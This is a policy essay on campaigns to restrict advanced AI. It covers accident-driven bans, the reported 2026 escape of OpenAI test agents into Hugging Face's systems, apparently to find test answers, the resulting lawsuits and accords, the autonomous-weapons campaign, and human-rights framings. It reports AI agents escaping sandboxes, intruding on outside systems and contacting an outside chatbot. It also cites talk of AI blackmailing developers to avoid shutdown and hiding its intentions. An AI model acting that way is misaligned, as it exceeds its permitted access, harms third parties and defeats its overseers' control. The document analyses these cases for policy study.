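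People also need to agree on the cause. Birkland used to think focusing events made causes clearer, but he changed his mind in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference draft. After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, for example, Americans blamed guns, video games, careless parents and underfunded schools. Congress passed harsher penalties and paid for school security, largely because it had the power to do those things.

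### A ban built on accidents

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne hope that an accident could lead to a "cultural plateau", their term for a ban on research into more powerful AI. Such a ban might have to last for thousands of years. They doubt that argument alone will get governments to agree to one, because countries disagree about the danger, AI is profitable, and a country that stops by itself falls behind. An accident might persuade the doubters and give every government the same obvious thing to forbid.

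Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 an AI system tries to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it, so nobody restricts AI. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had succeeded, people might have banned AI research in time. Cappelen and colleagues therefore recommend "accident leveraging", which means working very hard to turn an accident or near accident into a ban.

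In their view, an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if nobody could have avoided it by adjusting the system. Small accidents are common but change little, while an accident big enough to frighten every government may never happen, or may leave nobody alive to respond.

Three Mile Island, one of their precedents, hit an industry already in decline, whereas AI companies are growing very quickly. The accident would be an encouraging precedent because it hurt nobody and many people believe it stopped the construction of nuclear power stations in the United States. But Birkland cites research by Baumgartner and Jones which found that political support for nuclear power had already collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident.

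### Is it right to wait for accidents?

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published several replies. In one of them, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to raise the chance of serious accidents for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense, and only want people to respond well when one happens.

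That is a good defence of a campaigner who writes to a minister the day after a disaster, but it doesn't cover everything in their argument. They also suggested that supporters of their strategy might have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, because licensing would prevent more accidents. Someone who chooses the weaker rule for that reason is allowing accidents, in a fairly ordinary sense of "allowing".

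Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives the example of a regulator who wants a ban, knows it can't pass, and enforces the safety rules loosely in the hope of an accident. The regulator would be using the victims merely as a means to protect other people. A regulator who did not intend an accident would avoid that objection, but humanity's survival would then depend on an accident of the right size happening by chance.

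Vredenburgh nevertheless agrees that accidents are more promising than careful reflection. Governments sometimes follow a precautionary principle and avoid policies that carry a serious enough chance of very great harm. But each new AI model adds only a little risk and offers real benefits, so a government that judges models one at a time could approve them all and still end up in great danger.

She also points out that some dangers give no warning. For decades before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing went wrong that would have prompted stricter rules until the whole system was weak. If societies come to depend on AI in a similar way, there may be no accident that prompts stricter rules before the disaster. Regulators would have to test the whole system for weaknesses, as central banks now do.

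Sterri and Skjelbred have practical doubts too. A company can describe a small accident as a glitch that it has since fixed, and after a huge one it may be too late to act. Their biggest worry is that no warning will come, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer had to. The events of 2026 show that some AI systems do give warning signs, but a system able to hide its intentions might not.

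### The alternative of labour unrest

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs to bring about a ban. If AI put people out of work quickly in many countries at once, unions and small businesses might demand that governments freeze AI at a level that no longer threatened jobs. As a side effect, the freeze would protect everyone from more powerful systems. A company would also find it much harder to pass off millions of redundancies as a glitch.

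The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. When they disappear slowly, the unemployed tend to blame themselves for not retraining, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that people who want a ban might, in the short run, have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections or a basic income. They think this is less objectionable than relying on accidents, because societies already let firms replace workers with machines.

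They acknowledge that unemployed experts might be more willing to misuse AI, angry voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and tension between countries might rise. They also see that a movement can't easily lead workers against automation after helping to speed it up. They suggest that some people could hasten automation while others organise the backlash. But they doubt this would work if the public found out, which could easily happen because they published the idea in a journal.

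Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good case in which fear of job losses led to a permanent ban on automating something. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed machinery in the early nineteenth century, lost. Small exceptions exist, such as New Jersey's law against drivers pumping their own petrol. Unrest also tends to stay within one country, so unemployed Americans would have little influence on Chinese policy. And once an economy depends on AI, removing it becomes harder, so fast automation could make a ban less likely.

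Sterri and Skjelbred answer the objection that dangerous models might exist before most people lose their jobs by arguing that companies need huge investments to build such models, and that investors will want to see profitable products first. This is plausible for models that companies sell. But an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the breach of Hugging Face, so a system can cause trouble before it takes anybody's job.

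### The incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but agents using them got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they were active for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. About 700 agents took part, according to the lawsuit described in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

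No person is known to have told the agents to attack. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with such tests.

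On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of the incidents public. Some of the alleged incidents involved Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

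A smaller incident on 20 September may matter more to campaigners. OpenAI had tightened its security by then, but an agent still escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, yet the run continued for another two hours before a person intervened.

### What followed

OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot" in its report of 26 August. A week earlier it had announced a two-week pause in part of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. After the September escape, it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved a model planned for public release in October.

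People in the industry also called for slower progress. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Industry employees signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

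US Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Altman on 9 September that "new, disturbing evidence" had led him to open an inquiry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Democrats sent their own questions, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes growing concern in Washington about AI that eludes human control. Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Altman declined an invitation to testify, Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Hawley wanted developers to be liable for damage, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead.

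The day before the hearing, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the signatories agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI.

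Courts may be more demanding. Also on 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, asked a California court to forbid OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computers without permission. It didn't ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

California filed its own lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and wants a court to order monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. It might count violations differently, but the court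 order would probably matter more than the fine.

### How much did the incidents cause?

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest effect. Soon after its agents escaped, the company stopped work it had wanted to do and said it needed better safeguards.

Hawley was already a committed critic before the Senate inquiry into the breach, having co-sponsored a bill in 2025 to require government testing of advanced AI. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he also cited recent warnings about existential risk. California was already regulating chatbots because of the deaths of teenagers. This fits Birkland's account, in which focusing events break deadlocks and speed up existing trends but rarely create new policies by themselves.

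The accord is the hardest to attribute to the breach. The breach made some White House response more likely, but several of the companies already had safety frameworks and gave up little by signing. The accord could even slow down a law. Birkland notes that opponents of change try to delay until the alarm has passed, and a senator who doesn't want to vote on liability can now suggest waiting to see whether the accord works.

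A pollster would have to repeat an earlier question in the same words to find out whether the incidents changed public opinion. Verasight's 2025 question about losing human oversight would suit this well, because OpenAI's engineers did lose oversight. Most Americans were already at least somewhat concerned, so the share who were extremely concerned would be the most useful figure to compare.

It is also too early to judge the effect on policy. Birkland looks for an event's effects over about two years, which here means until the summer of 2028.

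### Who did it, and who was hurt?

After the incidents, campaigners could for the first time name a company, cite its own admission that the event was a warning, and point to a detailed record of what the agents had done. But they still had no injured person and no picture of damage, because the data centre looked the same after the breach as before. The table compares the breach with the two American accidents.

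| | Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Oil on birds, sea mammals and beaches | None | None |
| Remedy ready | Yes: bills had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years | Disputed between two hostile camps | Several, from liability to a ban on superintelligence |
| Agreed cause | Largely: a tanker hit a reef | No | Partly: OpenAI's agents did it, but people disagree about why |
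| Result | A federal law in 1990 | Little that was concrete | By mid-November, pauses, a voluntary accord, inquiries and lawsuits |

The dispute over the cause matters because the cause determines the remedy. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a company culture that puts growth before safety. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that Bonta says the same of the other incidents. OpenAI puts more weight on the technology. It wrote in August that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed.

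This is awkward for people who want a ban, because the more convincingly California shows that OpenAI was careless, the easier it is to conclude that a careful company could do the same work safely. The remedy would then be a better testing environment, which is what Bonta has asked for. By the philosophers' test, an accident that a few adjustments could have prevented is a poor basis for a ban.

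The escape on 20 September is the best reply, because it happened after OpenAI had tried to fix the problem. That failure supports a demand that companies prove they can contain a model before they train a stronger one, although it doesn't prove that no fix will work. Many campaigners already want something close to this.

### When nothing terrible happens

A near miss can also make people feel safer. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear industry representatives were keen to talk to Congress. With no victims to contradict them, they were able to argue that the accident was really a success because several layers of protection had worked as intended.

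Experts can make the same mistake about their own work. Foam broke off the fuel tank of the American space shuttle on many flights, and each time the crew came home. Managers began to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and seven astronauts died.

AI companies could tell a similar story about 2026. If OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times and nobody died, someone could take this as 80 warnings or as good evidence that such incidents are harmless. But 80 incidents are too few to show that they are harmless. If each one had a 3.7% chance of killing somebody, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody died in any of them (0.963⁸⁰), so the record can't rule out a risk of that size. It is also weak evidence about future agents, which will be more capable than those that escaped in 2026.

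The reassuring view is partly right. Hugging Face noticed the intruders, investigators worked out what had happened, and OpenAI changed its procedures. Industries such as aviation became much safer by learning from small failures, without being banned, and people who hold this view can reasonably ask why AI should be different. Campaigners have to answer that a sufficiently capable system might leave no one able to learn from the failure, a claim that no incident so far has tested.

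People also need to know about near misses to learn from them. If California is right, the public had heard of only about a third of OpenAI's incidents. A duty to report every loss of control would give campaigners a fuller record and let sceptics check whether the incidents were becoming more serious.

Campaigners also have a practical reason to support measures that prevent accidents, even if an accident would help their cause. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident will struggle to use it convincingly.

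## Using the campaign against autonomous weapons to reach wider limits on AI

The campaign against autonomous weapons is the oldest international campaign about AI, and it has won over far more governments than any campaign about extinction from AI. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations for negotiations on rules for these weapons. Some of the organisations behind the campaign also want limits on the most capable AI models. If governments agreed that people must keep control of weapons, campaigners could ask them to apply the same principle to AI more widely. But in November a conference in Geneva failed to start the negotiations that those states had voted for.

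### How the campaign reached Geneva

An autonomous weapon needn't look like a robot or use AI. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives on it without anyone having picked out that particular radar. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone isn't autonomous if a distant pilot chooses the target and decides when to fire.

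According to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer 2020), academics were worried about autonomous weapons long before governments were. In 2009 some of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which spent the next few years alerting other experts. The issue advanced quickly after Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012. Within two years, a UN human rights investigator had reported on it, governments had raised it at the General Assembly, and diplomats had begun to discuss it in Geneva.

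Some organisers of the new Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. They briefed diplomats at UN meetings and lobbied ministries at home. By 2020 the coalition had 160 member organisations, and it now has more than 300. Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously credit civil society with getting autonomous weapons onto the UN's arms control agenda.

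The campaign sought its ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Most member states thought this was the right place, and campaigners could speak at its meetings. In 1995 its members had banned blinding lasers before armies used them in battle, an encouraging precedent for banning another future weapon. The United States and Russia belong to the convention, so the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would take part. But members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

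### A weapon without a wound

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with the successful ones against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it was copying them too closely. Autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise for several reasons:

- No iconic image: an autonomous drone can look exactly like one with a remote pilot, so a photograph doesn't show what is wrong with it. In 2020 campaigners had no pictures of victims either.
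- No characteristic wound: landmines tear off legs and lasers burn eyes. Almost any weapon can be autonomous, so a victim's injuries show only that a bullet or bomb hit him.
- No clear category: autonomy is a function that an army can add to a weapon and use for some tasks but not others. This makes it difficult to draw a line between forbidden weapons and permitted ones.
- A name from science fiction: "killer robots" gets attention, and news outlets often illustrate it with the Terminator. It also helps opponents argue that the weapons don't exist yet and that talks are premature.
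- A weak fit with the laws of war: armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, and campaigners argued that machines couldn't. But machines may learn to do it, perhaps better than people, and even opponents of the weapons accept that some uses could be lawful. Human control over the use of force was not yet a binding legal principle.

The last problem is especially serious because, if campaigners object mainly to the mistakes machines make, their case weakens whenever engineers improve the machines.

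Rosert and Sauer therefore advised campaigners to argue from human dignity. On this view, a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object, however accurate it is. They also recommended demanding human control instead of a ban, so that campaigners wouldn't have to define a category of forbidden weapons. They suggested staying within the convention and challenging its practice of deciding by consensus, which its text doesn't require.

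The dignity argument has weaknesses too. A defender of the weapons can answer that a bomb dropped by a human pilot does little to respect its victims' dignity either, and that if machines killed fewer civilians, insisting on human decisions would mean more civilian deaths. Campaigners would also have to define human control, since a soldier who approves a computer's suggested target every thirty seconds is making decisions, but perhaps not in a meaningful sense.

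Their analysis covers only three campaigns, and they acknowledge that it can't show which parts of a strategy matter most. Sauer belongs to the robot arms control committee, so the criticism comes from someone who shares the campaign's concerns.

Campaigners had begun to take the first two pieces of advice by 2020 and have since largely followed them. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and weapons that target people. A Red Cross expert objected that weapons of the second kind reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Under the ICRC's proposal, other autonomous weapons, such as systems that shoot down missiles, could remain legal with restrictions. Stop Killer Robots takes a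 similar position, although it has kept its name.

### What war has changed

Autonomous weapons are now much harder to dismiss as science fiction. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) describes drones in the Russia-Ukraine war whose software takes over for the final approach to the target. It also notes that the Israeli army used AI to compile target lists in Gaza. Neither example necessarily meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person may still have chosen or approved the target.

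Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, nobody had confirmed a case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. But activists say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few places, though not on a large scale, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Both could be right, since such a drone might have attacked a vehicle or a building, or killed someone in a case where investigators could not rule out that a person had chosen the target.

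The lack of confirmation illustrates the difficulty that Rosert and Sauer described. According to Common Dreams, Ukraine accused Russia of using an AI-guided drone that hit a propane tank at a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia. A photograph of the burned station could show the damage, but not whether a person or a computer had selected the tank. To prove that a weapon acted autonomously, investigators would probably need its software or records from the army that used it.

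War has therefore made the campaign more urgent but has not given it the image it lacked. It has also strengthened the opposition, because armies that have these weapons or expect to have them soon are reluctant to accept limits.

### The call by 163 states

In 2020 only 30 members of the convention supported the campaign's call for a ban. By September 2026, 76 states, including 70 members, openly favoured moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable, because a country can agree to negotiate without wanting a ban. But those 70 states make up more than half of the convention's 128 members.

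That month the convention's expert group finished its work. According to a United Nations transcript, the group had reached consensus on a set of elements for an instrument but had not decided whether the instrument would be binding. In August the ICRC (2026) had reviewed a draft and considered it a strong enough basis for negotiations, although it wanted several additions. American and Russian delegates then spent about 15 hours amending the text. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, they removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

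The 163 states voted in October in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five states that voted against.

The number of supporters had hardly changed since 2023, when, according to the ICRC, 164 states backed a resolution stressing the urgent need to address the problems these weapons raise. But the 2026 resolution went further by calling for negotiations. The United States had supported the 2023 resolution in the full General Assembly.

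About 84% of UN members voted for negotiations, far more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. But voting for negotiations is much easier for a government than giving up a weapon. The opponents also include some of the states whose behaviour a rule would most need to change.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia objected that day to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Delegates therefore did much of their work in closed informal meetings. On the last night they had to leave the main hall because technicians needed it for the opening ceremony of the chess world championship, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

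Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for finishing them within a year, while the United States proposed five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the American proposal and said countries could agree on a treaty in 15 months. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

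Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed. He works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his account is detailed:

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | Every important part was in dispute, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
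| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | To "negotiate" an instrument by consensus, including "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | To "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

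States adopted the last version shortly before five in the morning, after arguing over one verb. "Negotiate" would have implied that they were working towards an agreement among governments, perhaps a treaty, whereas experts can "elaborate" a document that never binds anyone. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

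The experts have two years to develop the instrument. They can also recommend its legal form, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews. The mandate was vague enough that ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reported it as a decision to open formal negotiations.

Earlier mandates help show how much the campaign gained. In 2021 members told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Members now use "elaborate" again, but for an instrument instead of possible measures. The experts' task has become more definite in five years, which is real progress, but the UN and the Red Cross had asked in 2023 for a finished treaty by 2026.

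### Who objected, and how people reacted

Russia resisted most openly. ABC Color also names the United States and Israel as obstacles, mainly because they opposed a binding instrument. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a text everyone could accept. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia.

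Reports conflict on where European governments stand. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed a new binding law, but also says that European states, along with Ukraine, China and Iran, supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Common Dreams counts France and Germany in a coalition calling for action. France seems to have wanted something in between, since Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes its attempt to combine binding and non-binding rules. The consensus rule makes it harder to tell which governments want a treaty, because a government that doesn't can let Russia block it.

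Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could see it positively or negatively. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on the call by the 163. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

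The consensus rule was still in place, although Rosert and Sauer had advised campaigners to contest it. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments that they could take a procedural option if consensus failed, but in November the conference still decided by consensus. Better arguments may have helped the campaign win a majority, but they couldn't help much against a country that had a veto and no instructions to negotiate.

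Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought this was premature, because too few governments supported the campaign and no influential state was leading them. Both conditions have since improved. The 76 states that favour negotiations make up about 39% of UN members, and Austria, which put forward the 2023 resolution, has offered to work with any state willing to negotiate. But a treaty made outside the convention would probably begin without the United States and Russia.

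### What the weapons campaign can lend

A shared demand for human control is the most obvious link between autonomous weapons and loss of control. After the conference, the Red Cross said that AI systems were showing they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, and that this made rules on weapons more urgent. Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) reports the same argument. The mention of testing may refer to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. AI campaigners benefit from having a gatekeeper with the Red Cross's reputation treat loss of control as a real problem.

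So far, the weapons campaign has gained more from this link than the campaign for wider limits has. The Red Cross used evidence about general AI systems to argue for rules on weapons, but didn't ask governments to restrict the systems themselves.

The weapons campaign has also trained diplomats. Rosert and Sauer describe how quickly they learned about autonomy after 2014. Officials in countries such as Austria, Brazil and Mexico have spent years discussing what human control means and how to write a rule about it, and they could use that experience to work on an agreement about advanced AI. They have also learned to describe a machine by what it does rather than what it looks like, which would help with AI models because a dangerous model looks like any other.

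The Future of Life Institute campaigns both against autonomous weapons and for wider limits on AI. It has worked against the weapons for more than a decade and was the main force behind *Slaughterbots*, a widely seen video about them. It also organised the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. On 23 September 2026, the day Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council, it co-sponsored a forum on autonomous weapons at Nigeria House in New York. The institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the other sponsors as six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. The institute can ask ministers it knows from the weapons campaign for meetings about wider limits on AI.

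AI campaigners could also apply Rosert and Sauer's advice about what to demand. Superintelligence is as hard to define as killer robots, but campaigners don't have to agree on whether a system is superintelligent to demand that its developers prove they can control it.

### Why a weapons treaty might stop short

The laws of war apply to armed conflict, but AI companies train their models in civilian data centres. The expert group's draft definition is similarly limited. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of one or more weapons with technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This definition doesn't cover the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, because they weren't part of a weapon. The draft also had a bracketed phrase confining the definition to the scope of the convention.

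A treaty could get every army to give up autonomous weapons without changing how companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models. Many of these weapons don't need a frontier model. The Harpy, for example, is a drone that attacks radars, and it only has to recognise a radar signal.

The word "control" also means different things in the two campaigns. An army that launches an autonomous weapon has chosen not to approve each target, and it could obey a rule on human control by having a person approve each one. A company that loses control of an AI system presumably meant to keep it, and can't regain it by deciding to. Researchers would first have to work out how to control systems much more capable than people. Until they do, a treaty could only forbid companies to build such systems.

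The proposed prohibition on unpredictable weapons comes closest to addressing both concerns. An army that wanted a frontier model to choose targets would have to show that the model behaved predictably enough for an operator to foresee the effects. This would be difficult for a model that had escaped from its developer's tests. Inspectors and engineers who learned to assess predictability for weapons might later use the same methods on civilian models. But the prohibition would not apply to a model until someone connected it to a weapon.

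The two campaigns also need different countries to join. If the weapons campaign leaves the convention, it might still stigmatise autonomous weapons without the largest military powers, as the landmine campaign did with landmines. A treaty on frontier AI would achieve much less without the United States and China. Leaving the convention might therefore be the best way to get a weapons treaty, but it might also leave AI campaigners to build on a treaty that the governments they most need had not joined.

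A close alliance might even damage the weapons campaign, which has spent years trying to show that autonomous weapons are a present problem with practical remedies. If its members start talking about superintelligence, opponents can again complain that its concerns are science fiction. The two causes have already begun to share some vocabulary. Before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke of the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons, although her organisation's case rests mainly on unlawful killing and harm to civilians.

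For these reasons, AI campaigners can probably gain more from the weapons campaign's people and its principle of human control than from a treaty. According to Antena 3, the American delegation said that President Trump and President Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons at their meetings that week, which is a sign that the principle can reach the countries that matter. The United States still hesitated to accept a binding treaty, but AI campaigners could ask both governments whether people should also keep control of AI systems that aren't weapons, and what a company should have to prove before it builds one.

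## Attaching AI limits to human rights, humanitarian or nonproliferation norms

Campaigners can do less persuading if they present a new norm as part of one that people already accept. Scholars call this grafting. It appeals to campaigners on AI catastrophe because the older norm already establishes why the harm is wrong, so they depend less on having their own victims to point to. The campaign against autonomous weapons grafted its demands onto the laws of war. People who want wider limits on AI have looked to human rights, the humanitarian case against nuclear weapons, and the treaties against the spread of nuclear and biological weapons.

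### What makes a graft take

*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price 1998) argues that campaigners changed governments' minds about landmines partly through grafting, which means attaching a new norm to established ones. They connected mines to the rule that armies must not attack civilians, and to the older taboo against poison gas, which also harms soldiers and civilians alike. The resemblance was real, but campaigners had to point it out repeatedly. They also demanded that governments explain in public why they needed mines, which shifted the burden of proof to the governments.

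A parent who wants a school to ban e-cigarettes could present studies of teenagers' lungs or point out that the school already bans cigarettes. The second argument is quicker because both rules protect the same pupils from much the same habit, and the teachers already know how to enforce the cigarette ban.

Grafting a new norm onto an old one can still fail. If a school extends its smoking ban to vaping, a pupil may argue that vapour isn't smoke, or the school may enforce the smoking ban so badly that nobody respects it. If the old rule lets teachers smoke behind the kitchen, the new one will probably let them vape there, because the new norm inherits the old one's exceptions as well as its authority.

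Exceptions in the laws of war made the landmine campaigners' case harder, because armies could reply that mines were already allowed if soldiers marked and fenced the minefields. In 1996 the Red Cross answered with a study, endorsed by dozens of military officers, which concluded that mines were not useful enough in battle to justify the suffering they caused.

### The right to life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined, recognizes every human being's inherent right to life and requires the law to protect it. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, published an interpretation well suited to AI campaigners' case. The Committee says states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to their lives, including threats from private companies, and that a state can violate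 the right even if nobody dies. It also says states must regulate companies on their territory whose work foreseeably endangers people abroad. The interpretation isn't binding, but courts and governments take it seriously.

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, who heads the UN human rights office, warned in a speech to the Human Rights Council that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. He said the countries hosting AI and its supply chains should at least unite around "agreed red lines" (Farge, 2026, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose existential threat*). He also suggested where one line might go, saying that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). By that standard, OpenAI's agents were already too powerful in July.

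A week later Türk published an open letter calling voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He wanted AI companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means identifying in advance whom their work could hurt and preventing that harm. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports that he also asked for common safety standards and independent monitoring inside companies. He began with discrimination and surveillance, which already have victims, before turning to AI agents that escape their developers' control. A human rights campaign can easily include both kinds of harm, since the same office deals with them.

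The human rights route brings in courts, national human rights commissions and Türk's staff, and could bring in large organisations such as Amnesty International. These organisations usually seek regulation, an investigation when something goes wrong, and compensation for victims. Compensation is useless after a catastrophe. Regulation could help prevent one, but human rights law doesn't specify how much risk is too much or how a regulator should test a model.

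Human rights can also be used to argue against limits on AI. Under another UN covenant, everyone has a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. A patient with an incurable disease could argue that a ban on more capable AI delays a cure. A court would then have to weigh a possible cure against a possible disaster.

### Do people who haven't been harmed have a claim?

Most people would say that a man wrongs his sleeping neighbour if he points a revolver at her with one bullet in its six chambers and pulls the trigger, even if the gun doesn't fire and she never finds out. If so, a company that takes a serious chance with everyone's life can wrong people without killing them.

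Drivers impose a small risk of death on pedestrians, but few people think every car journey violates pedestrians' rights. Whether imposing a risk violates someone's rights depends on the size of the risk, the reason for taking it, and whether the people at risk have any say. AI companies can argue that they are like drivers because their products are useful. Campaigners can reply that the public agreed to traffic laws through elected governments, while no comparable law lets a company risk losing control of a very capable system. Neither side can settle the matter without an estimate of the risk, and experts' estimates differ widely.

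People can also have a right without being able to bring a case over it. More than 6,000 people in the Netherlands complained to the Human Rights Committee that their government's agreement to host nuclear cruise missiles threatened their right to life. In 1993 the Committee refused to consider the complaint because the missile plans had not put the complainants in imminent danger. It would probably refuse a complaint from opponents of an AI laboratory too, much as the European Court of Human Rights ruled the complaints of the four individual Swiss women in the climate case inadmissible. The Committee's 2018 interpretation is therefore more useful for explaining to a government what it owes its people than for taking it to court.

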